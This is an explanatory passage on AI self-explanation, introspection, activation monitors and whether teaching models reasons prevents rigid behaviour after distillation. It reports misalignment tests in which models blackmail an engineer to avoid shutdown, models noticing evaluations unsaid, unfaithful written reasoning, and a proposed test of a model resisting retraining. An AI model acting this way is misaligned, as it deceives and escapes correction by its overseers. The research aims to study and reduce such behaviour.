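Models can also misdescribe their methods when nobody has interfered with them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together, these gave 95. Neither route carried a 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but training shaped how it adds without requiring the two to match.

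This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves as an onlooker would. Other experiments are closer to their stocking study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the first option was the correct answer to every example question in the prompt. Models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their explanations did not mention this. In similar tests, researchers planted hints about the answer. Models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

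A model's stated reason can also be what produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked the model what other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found activity representing pre-eclampsia before the model wrote the word. When they suppressed this activity, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of another disease it had also represented.

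The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successful cases. Their examples show that both accurate and false explanations occur, but not how common either is.

### What do models know about themselves?

*Looking Inward* (2024) applied a standard like Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker test to AI. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. But it struggled to predict its longer outputs, such as stories.

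Later results conflict. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, for judgements about language, a model's apparent advantage in describing itself came largely from comparing it with models unlike it. A sufficiently similar model did about as well. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), although this ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks.

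The most relevant finding for compiled procedures is that models can sometimes state a rule they learned only from examples. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites several studies that found this and notes that training can improve the ability. A distilled model might therefore be able to tell a user that it always recommends Swift for Saturday deliveries. That would be useful, but if developers trained the model on answers alone, it might not connect the rule with the reason for it, which is that only Swift delivered on Saturdays.

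Other researchers alter a model's activations and test whether it can report the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how much such successes prove. They disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. However, a probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random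 parameters. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning.

An internal state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still detect when the model answered. The model could learn to name the state perfectly, but without that training, it reported the state almost no more often when researchers asked about it than it did in matched control conditions.

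Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that when models were trained in the ordinary way to describe themselves, they learned to base their reports on signals that merely correlated with the one they were supposed to report. Similarly, a stockbroker asked to explain her decisions may recite the rules she learned, whether or not she follows them. Altering the signal during training and teaching the model to report the altered value made its reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

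### Is this confabulation?

The addition example is the closest match to human confabulation, because the model gave its explanation after the answer and described what a person would typically do. The definition also requires the explanation to be sincere, which is hard to judge in a language model. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is different because it can still change the answer, as it did with the Python question. A probe that predicts the answer early may therefore be detecting a leaning that the model could revise.

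A model may also decide on an answer early without having compiled the reasoning behind it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered Sacramento. A probe that predicted "Austin" before the model wrote anything could thus be detecting the result of fresh reasoning. The addition example also doesn't show that the model ever carried the 1 and later stopped, as a practised person might have.

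Researchers could look for a compiled decision by telling a distilled model that the courier Swift no longer delivers on Saturdays, then using a probe to predict its choice before it reasons. If the probe predicted Swift and the model then reasoned its way to another courier, the model would resemble the people who overcame a practised key press when they had time. If the model instead found new arguments for Swift, its written reasoning would be justifying a choice the old procedure had already produced.

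### Internal readouts as evidence

Developers increasingly need such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers are growing more worried that written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team has therefore moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

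Some tools now translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but such descriptions could still be plausible but false, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

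Simpler tools need correcting too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's activations, partly by filtering out spurious words. Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and Rubin and colleagues warn that the model may not use it. The evidence that the model uses it is stronger when altering the activations changes the answer as researchers predicted, as in the Texas and California example. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

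## Does learning the reasons along with the behaviour prevent rigidity?

A monitor that reads activations might show that a distilled model is about to recommend Swift for a reason that no longer holds. Developers would rather prevent the mistake, so they might try teaching the model why Swift was the right choice as well as the choice itself. Teachers hope for something similar when they explain a method instead of drilling it.

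In 1940, the psychologist George Katona used matchstick puzzles to compare memorizing a solution with understanding it. In one puzzle, 16 sticks form five squares, and the solver has to leave four squares by moving exactly three sticks. Some people memorized the moves, while others got help seeing the principle behind them. Five squares have 20 sides, so with 16 sticks, four sticks must each be a side of two squares. Four squares have 16 sides, so the solver should move sticks until no two squares share one. The people who understood this did better on new puzzles, where the memorized moves no longer worked.

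### A control panel from Star Trek

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights so that one of the lights flashed. Half first learned that the panel fired the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power ran through a booster into two energy stores, and the operator selected a store and pressed its button to fire. This group studied a diagram and had to pass a quiz. The other half learned nothing about how the panel worked. Both groups then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults, until they got each one right three times in a row.

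Four of the fault procedures were inefficient on purpose. If the booster's light stayed off when the operator switched on the power, nothing could work, so she could have reported the fault at once. But the procedure required her to select a store and press its button first.

| | Knew how the panel worked | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
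| Correct over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Took a shortcut after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The explanation took 19 minutes to learn on average and saved less than 13 minutes of practice, so it made training longer overall. It helped more when people had to do something other than what they had practised. In the second test, the researchers asked everyone to look for shortcuts. The rote group's accuracy fell from 70% to about 60%, while the other group's stayed above 80%. In the test a week later, the researchers gave no particular instructions about shortcuts, and the people who knew how the panel worked still took them three times as often as the rote group. The statistical analysis counted every trial separately, although each person contributed 16 trials to each test, so the differences are less certain than they look.

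People who knew how the panel worked could still be rigid. In one fault, the light for the main store was on, but pressing its button did nothing. The light meant the store was working, so the weapon itself had to be broken, and the second store couldn't help. About 80% of the people who had learned how the panel worked tried the second store anyway, as did about 90% of the others. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the fault procedures into a single routine of trying the store they were told to use and then the other one. People may also have had a weak grasp of what the light meant. When the quiz asked about it, all 11 people whose individual answers the researchers could check got it wrong at least once before they passed.

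In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five who knew how the panel worked took an average of 7.4 actions to find a first procedure that needed at least 7. Four of the other five took an average of 26 actions to find a first procedure that needed only 5. But after two or three rounds of practice on the faults, both groups needed about eight actions per fault, so the number of actions no longer distinguished the people who knew the reasons from those who didn't.

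The kind of explanation matters too. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that people benefited from details that let them work out the exact steps, and that knowing the system's overall purpose or the principles behind it was not important. A person can deduce which button to press if she knows which button connects to which store, but not if she knows only that the panel fires weapons.

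### Teaching Claude why

AI developers have recently tried giving models reasons for good conduct. Their main test is agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent in a fictional company can cause harm to protect itself or its goals. In one scenario, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often the copies misbehaved in three such scenarios.

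| Training examples | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI resists temptations much like those in the test (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with replies that reason more about ethics | About 3% |
| The same kind of replies (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

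The AI resisted temptation in every example modelled on the test. To get more ethical reasoning in the replies Claude wrote, the researchers added instructions to its prompt, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The reasoning appeared in the reply to the user because they had switched off the model's private reasoning.

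The advice examples looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. In one, the security architect of a power grid wants to loosen a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an incident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit before knowing why the automatic response failed and whether anyone has fixed the causes. This resembles Chesterton's advice about the fence, so the example teaches a way of thinking about rules as well as a conclusion about one rule.

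### Better reasons or better writing?

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching principles can work better than training on good behaviour alone. Their results make this hard to establish, because the advice barely helped without the final rewriting step. In that step, a new copy of Claude revised each reply to better fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave.

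The unrevised replies also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude wrote them with instructions to follow the constitution. They presumably contained reasons too. If giving reasons were enough, these replies should have reduced misconduct by far more than three percentage points. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have changed the advice or made the replies clearer and more consistent with one another.

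The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem. The added instructions called for reasoning but also told Claude to oppose deception and follow established rules, so the replies may have shown better conduct as well as better reasons for it. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the conduct the same in every example and vary only the explanation. One set would have sound reasons, another irrelevant reasons of the same length and polish, and a third no reasons.

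The variety of the training data could also explain part of the result. Users' dilemmas cover a wider range of situations than thousands of near-copies of one test, and the model trained on the dilemmas did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them only weakly supports either explanation.

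### One set of preferences, two explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying only the explanation. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers wrote two that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the model valued affordable things, and in the other, it valued American things.

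They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents discussing the first spec and another copy on documents discussing the second. This stage, called midtraining, comes between a model's basic training on general text and its fine-tuning on conversations. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

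The documents described the values directly, but they don't explain the whole effect, because models that read them without the cheese training showed the values less strongly. The examples of behaviour seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents gave as the reason for them. Without an explanation, the cheese preferences fit both values equally well, just as someone who always picks up keys might want the keys themselves or want to open chests.

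### Compared with deliberative alignment

Li and colleagues then tested whether midtraining reduces agentic misalignment, and compared it with an existing method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the four steps the company used to train its o-series models to reason about safety rules before answering.

1. Developers put the relevant rules in the prompt, and a model reasons about a request and answers it.
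2. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the responses, and developers keep the good ones.
3. Developers delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning refers to the rules, so the model learns what they are and how to apply them.
4. In reinforcement learning, the second model rewards responses that follow the rules.

Deliberative alignment gives a model its developers' rules and trains it to recall them each time it answers. In earlier methods, developers used the rules only to choose or score the training answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

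Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify its means. They midtrained models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices before this training | 68% | 54% |
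| After fine-tuning with reasoning text, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| After midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The comparison slightly favours midtraining, because it left out the reinforcement learning that is part of full deliberative alignment. Midtraining also added 41 million tokens of documents that the other models never saw.

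The advantage of midtraining shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples, midtraining made a large difference, and Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning to reach the same level as it did without midtraining. With 80,000 examples that included reasoning, the model did about as well without midtraining as with it, and both versions almost stopped misbehaving. The test may have become too easy to show any remaining difference. Still, a developer with plenty of examples that include reasoning may not need a separate stage to teach the reasons.

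### Reasons or more rules?

A developer who worries that a few rules won't cover every situation could explain the rules or make them more detailed. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third was as long as the second but added more specific subrules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct, so detailed subrules can also help training carry over to new situations.

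Explanations reduced one kind of failure more than subrules did. Models that had learned only the five rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. A bare rule leaves room for convenient readings, and stating its purpose makes some of them harder to defend. Some reasoning models reinterpreted the wording of altered puzzles in a similar way.

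### When the documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs behaved well, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly. A third copy received no extra documents. All three then had reasoning training, mainly on mathematics and coding.

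On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On tests of ordinary conversation, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that documents about AI misbehaviour of either kind made models more alert to it.

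These results don't directly contradict the other two studies, because the documents had different contents. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AIs in general, while Li and colleagues used documents about how this particular model should behave and why. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own spec among the options it had not tried. But OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so the contrast isn't simply between stories and reasons. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of fictional stories.

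The training that followed the documents may matter more. Li and colleagues followed them with examples of the behaviour that the documents explained. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used tasks chosen to make a model less harmful. OpenAI followed its documents with long training on mathematics and code, which never required what the documents taught.

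Other training can also wear away such lessons, even without reinforcement learning. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents meant to teach a Llama model compassion lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Unused facts also fade in ACT-R, though probably by a different mechanism.

### Knowing a reason and acting on it

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted both methods for a more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. They listed the traits they wanted it to have, midtrained it on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and fine-tuned it on conversations that showed the traits. They then tested it in situations unlike the training conversations. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client who pressed it to agree with delusions.

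Fine-tuning on conversations improved the results on every alignment test. Midtraining on documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning, but it was hard to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities. These results support the general approach, but they give weaker support to the claim that models need to learn the reasons first, because fine-tuning on conversations produced much of the improvement without the documents.

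The early midtrained models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as the knowledge of Watson and colleagues' volunteers didn't always guide what they did. Kutasov and colleagues checked for the same problem and found that models which recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. That correlation is encouraging, but training on more documents could improve both measures for separate reasons.

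The Gemini team also saw a clear case of rigidity. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they trained it on vague questions where asking was sensible. It then asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?". Every example was reasonable, but the set contained too few cases where the model should simply answer. In ACT-R terms, the model had learned the action but not the condition for using it. The list of traits that worked best for midtraining also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects that this helped, but didn't test it separately.

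### Does the model use the reason when it chooses?

A reason could improve a model's behaviour in two ways. The model might consult the reason whenever it makes a choice, as deliberative alignment intends. Or the reason might affect only what the model learns, by making one interpretation of the examples more likely than another. In the second case, the model could behave well in many new situations, but it would be following a compiled procedure and might not detect when the reason stopped applying.

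Some evidence suggests that people consult reasons, at least early in practice. Kieras's simulation assumed that people work out each step from what they know about the device, and it predicted longer pauses before steps that needed more inference. The recorded pauses supported this. But the participants were beginners, and theories of skill predict that practice removes the inference. The people who tried the second energy store may already have started to skip the inference.

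The evidence from models is harder to interpret. Before training on the advice examples, models that chose blackmail often argued that their goal was too important to abandon. After training, in an example that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model considered five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles. The model seems to have used these reasons to decide, but a model's choice can be predictable before it starts to write, so training may have changed the choice and the arguments may have followed from it. Researchers could test this by altering the written reasons and checking whether the choice changes.

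The misconduct tests can't show whether learning the reasons prevents rigidity, because the right choice in all of them is to refrain. A model that always refused to do anything unusual would get a perfect score. Testing for rigidity also requires cases where the model shouldn't follow a rule because the rule's purpose never applied or no longer does. OpenAI included harmless requests when it tested deliberative alignment, and found that o1 was better than several other models both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless questions. But o1 differed from those models in more than its safety training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning about the rules was responsible.

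Researchers could easily extend the cheese experiment into a better test by telling both models that Brie now costs half as much as cream cheese. If the model that learned about affordability uses that reason, it should switch to Brie, while the model that learned about American values should not. If the researchers then add that the Brie comes from Wisconsin, the second model should become more willing to choose it. A model that keeps choosing cream cheese whatever it is told may have used the explanation to learn the preference, but its choice no longer depends on whether the explanation is true.

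## How far does the comparison between people and AI systems hold?

A model that kept choosing cream cheese after Brie became cheaper would look much like Ben dialling Ann's old number. But people and models could make the same mistake for different reasons, in which case a remedy that works for people might not work for models. The table pairs the main parts of the human account with their closest equivalents in AI.

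| In people | In AI models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A fact retrieved from memory | Reasoning text, or a fact in the prompt | Developers can read the text and delete it |
| A compiled rule | A trained response | A rule has a definite condition, while a response depends on many parameters |
| Practice | Training examples | People act and see what happens, while a distilled model only learns to match answers |
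| A goal that has lost its value | A changed objective | A rat falls ill or eats its fill, while a model usually gets a sentence in its prompt |

A model may also behave like a person only because its training text describes people. Schulz and Scheuber's *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and all three predicted the rise. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or had just continued the text predictably. Similarly, a model playing an experienced office manager might keep using an old courier because managers in books do.

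### Does the slow route survive?

Ben can still look up Ann's number, but a distilled model may have lost the ability to reason its way to an answer. If it has, it would be more rigid than a person, because a warning wouldn't help it.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested how well reasoning survives later training. Sheikh trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own written solutions to mathematics problems, then gave each copy further training unrelated to mathematics. The table shows the share of new problems the copies solved when made to start by reasoning.

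| Reasoning examples | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After harsher training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.2% |

Training one copy of the model repeatedly on the same solutions did no visible harm until it was later trained on bare answers. It then often stopped within a few lines, and making it continue recovered only 6.5% of the performance it had lost relative to the copy that saw each solution once. Five small updates, using 160 examples of reasoning, reversed almost all of that loss. The model needed this retraining to recover, whereas a person who slips usually needs only a moment to think.

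The other two copies show that training on bare answers does not always damage reasoning, but that stage lasted only twenty updates. Sheikh also trained a small add-on and left the model's original parameters unchanged, which may have made recovery easier.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that had explanations but no separate reasoning text. This training could quickly stop the models from producing complete reasoning, although in several cases they still did well when they reasoned. The researchers prevented much of this by not rewarding the models for leaving the reasoning out.

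Whether the student could already reason also matters. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that distillation can preserve a teacher's visible behaviour while discarding its hidden abilities, so a new model trained only on answers may never learn to reason. A model that once reasoned may still be able to. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), a model set to answer without reasoning began to reason again during training, and its accuracy rose sharply. Developers can also keep a second version that reasons, as in *ThinkSwitch* (2026), which blends the two versions' parameters to stop them diverging. Without the blending, scores fell towards zero.

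### Variety, side effects and imitation

Luchins's students saw five nearly identical problems, while a model may train on thousands of varied ones. Variety should make a model less rigid, but only if the examples vary the fact that later changes. Training on ten thousand parcels with different weights and destinations won't teach a model to check which couriers deliver on Saturdays if Swift is the only one that does in every example.

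ACT-R adds one narrow rule at a time, whereas training a neural network adjusts parameters that many behaviours share. Learning to answer courier questions immediately could therefore change how a model handles unrelated questions, just as everyday instructions made Sheikh's drilled copy worse at mathematics. This makes the effects of distillation harder to predict, but not always worse. Correcting a model about Swift might make it more careful about other couriers, whereas Ben learns nothing about his dentist's number from having another number wrong.

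Children copy useless steps partly because they see them as rules or want to get on with the adult. A student model can copy them without these motives, because training penalizes any departure from the example, so we should expect it to copy them at least as faithfully as a child does. But there is no obvious reason to expect it to object when someone else skips them, unless its training text taught it to.

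Developers can study and correct a model in ways that teachers can't with a pupil. They can test identical copies under different conditions, examine their activations and retrain them. But a model's mistake can also affect more people. A driver who takes the wrong road delays only herself, while a distilled model could give the same outdated advice to every customer until someone noticed.

### When does a habit become a goal?

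A model that still recommends Swift may have no goal of promoting Swift, so persistence alone is weak evidence that a means has become an end. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to, but it doesn't search for anything. A trained network may similarly consist of heuristics (rules of thumb) that training has tuned, or it may run a search of its own.

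They expect search to be more useful when a system faces many different situations. In their simplified model, training has a fixed amount of optimizing effort, *P*, to spend. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building a search ability that contributes *x* in every situation, and it divides the rest among *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. Each situation then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

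Suppose *P* is 1,000, and building a search ability uses 600 of it and adds 20 in every kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, tuned heuristics alone provide 100 for each, while search plus tuning with the remaining 400 provides 60. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone provide 10 for each and the combination provides 24. A model that only recommends couriers would therefore probably rely on heuristics, while an agent that does many kinds of work has more to gain from search.

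Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalizing a system for taking time will favour heuristics over search. Training a model to answer at once imposes such a penalty, so distillation should make simple persistence more likely and planning less likely. But if a system does learn to search, the same pressure may lead it to pursue a goal that is easier to work out than the intended one. Human evolution compiled the goal itself in this way. A child avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts, without working out that an injury might slightly reduce her chances of having children twenty years later.

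These arguments are tentative. Hubinger and colleagues say that "optimizer" has no precise general definition, that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals, and that their comparison with evolution would not survive intense scrutiny. Heuristics and search are also hard to separate in today's reasoning models, which can write out a plan and still follow a habitual way of reasoning.

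The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point about evolution in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). People who wanted above all to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. Most people like cookies because sugar was scarce and valuable to their ancestors. Natural selection cannot "see" an individual's situation and adjust behaviour to suit it, as the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides put it (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). Yudkowsky compares an adaptation to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists in its designer's mind and not in the tool.

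One objection is that a system can execute a procedure and pursue a goal at the same time. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it searches for winning moves. The cookie example also combines the two, because taste buds make people *want* sweet food, and people then plan how to get it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a similar example, in which its author got hunger from evolution but worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating cheese. A compiled procedure is therefore more worrying if it produces a goal the system can plan towards than if it only produces an answer.

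In his 2007 essay *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky writes that he rarely sees people lose track of the purpose of plans they devised themselves. For example, someone who drives to a shop for chocolate and finds none won't stand outside opening and closing the car door. He thinks the danger is greater in organizations, and for people who learned a method from someone else, such as a swordsman who was taught to parry but not why. A model trained only on answers resembles this swordsman, even if the answers came from its own earlier reasoning.

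But the trip to the shop is an easy case because the plan is only minutes old. The driver chose her own route to work and, after years of practice, still drove to the wrong office. Readers of the essay raised another objection, that an institution that seems to have lost its purpose may have one the critic missed. For example, schools that teach badly may still look after children while their parents work.

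Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, call evolution a bad analogy for inner alignment. Their theory is about what people learn during their lives, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. On this view, human values are made of shards, so habits and values may differ only in degree.

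The theory suggests how practice could produce purposes, but it may overstate the role of context. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learning less dependent on particular contexts. McDougall's objection to Allport also applies, since the theory has to explain why so many well-practised and useful actions, such as getting dressed, never become values.

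*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of such a change in AI agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In one version, an agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. When the fund reached a set size, the agent was supposed to sell its high-emission shares and return to the main goal. All four models drifted further from their main goal after pursuing the temporary one for longer, though by very different amounts.

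Arike and colleagues found that agents were more prone to copy earlier patterns as the conversation grew longer. An agent that keeps buying the same shares for this reason may have no attachment to profit, even though it can look as if a means has become an end. Starting a new conversation would also remove the pattern.

### A devaluation test for a distilled model

To compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, Schulz and Scheuber propose an outcome devaluation test for AI agents trained by reward. Researchers could adapt it to find out whether distillation makes a model keep behaving the same way when the reasons for that behaviour no longer hold.

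The teacher would reason about thousands of parcels that must arrive on a Saturday, with prompts stating that only Swift delivers then. A copy of the same model would then train on the prompts and choices alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, calls this distillation without rationale. It describes the teacher's choices as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *r*, *x*) × *p*(*r* | *x*)

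Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is a line of reasoning and *y* is the choice, and the sum covers every line of reasoning the teacher might write. Suppose the teacher thinks about Saturdays 90% of the time and then always chooses Swift. The other 10% of the time it compares prices and chooses Swift half the time, so overall it chooses Swift 95% of the time. If the prompt says that Swift has stopped Saturday deliveries, thinking about Saturdays rules Swift out, and the total falls to 5%. The student has learned to choose Swift 95% of the time without learning how that figure depends on the reasoning.

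In the test, every prompt would include the fact that Swift no longer delivers on Saturdays but another courier does. Each prompt would start a new conversation and give no feedback, so the model couldn't learn from its mistakes. The invented numbers below show the percentage of answers that still recommend Swift.

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12% | 5% |
| Student trained on 5,000 examples | 45% | 8% |
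| Student trained on 50,000 examples | 70% | 40% |

Only the difference from the original model counts as an effect of distillation. For the student trained on 5,000 examples, that difference is 33 points when it answers at once and 3 when it reasons, so this student would resemble a person who can overcome a habit by thinking. For the student trained on 50,000 examples, the difference falls only from 58 points to 35 when it reasons. Either this student has become worse at reasoning, or its reasoning now favours Swift too.

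That version changes a fact. Researchers could instead devalue the goal by leaving Swift's Saturday service as it was and saying that the customer now cares only about price and that Swift is the most expensive option. A student might adjust to one change but not the other, just as people may find it easier to stop a practised response than to replace it.

The test would need several controls.

- **Comprehension.** Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. Researchers should therefore ask in a separate conversation whether Swift delivers on Saturdays, using the same prompt. Suppose the student with 50,000 examples answers correctly for 900 of 1,000 prompts and still recommends Swift for 610 of those. Its persistence is then 68% where it understood the change, so misunderstanding explains little of the 70%.
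- **Amount and variety of training.** Some students should see the same examples repeatedly and others new ones each time. Another group should train on prompts in which the Saturday courier varies. If only this group adjusts, the lack of variety caused the persistence, rather than training on answers alone.
- **A copy that only reads the examples.** Schulz and Scheuber suggest putting training material in an untrained copy's prompt. If that copy also sticks with Swift, the result doesn't show that training had any effect beyond what reading the examples would produce.
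- **Repeated training runs.** In Sheikh's experiments, the extra damage from repeated solutions ranged from about 13 to 61 points under the same later training, so a single student could be misleading.

Schulz and Scheuber would also silence the pathway inside the agent that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent then adjusts to the change, the pathway was probably causing the persistence. If it doesn't, the agent may predict the results of its choices poorly. The test works only if researchers can tell that pathway apart from the parts that weigh outcomes, which may be difficult in a large language model.

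A further version could test whether using Swift had become a goal for the student. Researchers could remove Swift from the list of couriers and let the student send messages and edit the list. A student with only a compiled response might still name Swift or choose another courier. A student with the goal might put Swift back on the list, or object to retraining that would make it recommend other couriers. The original model should take the same test, because it might also restore Swift if it thought Swift had been removed by mistake.
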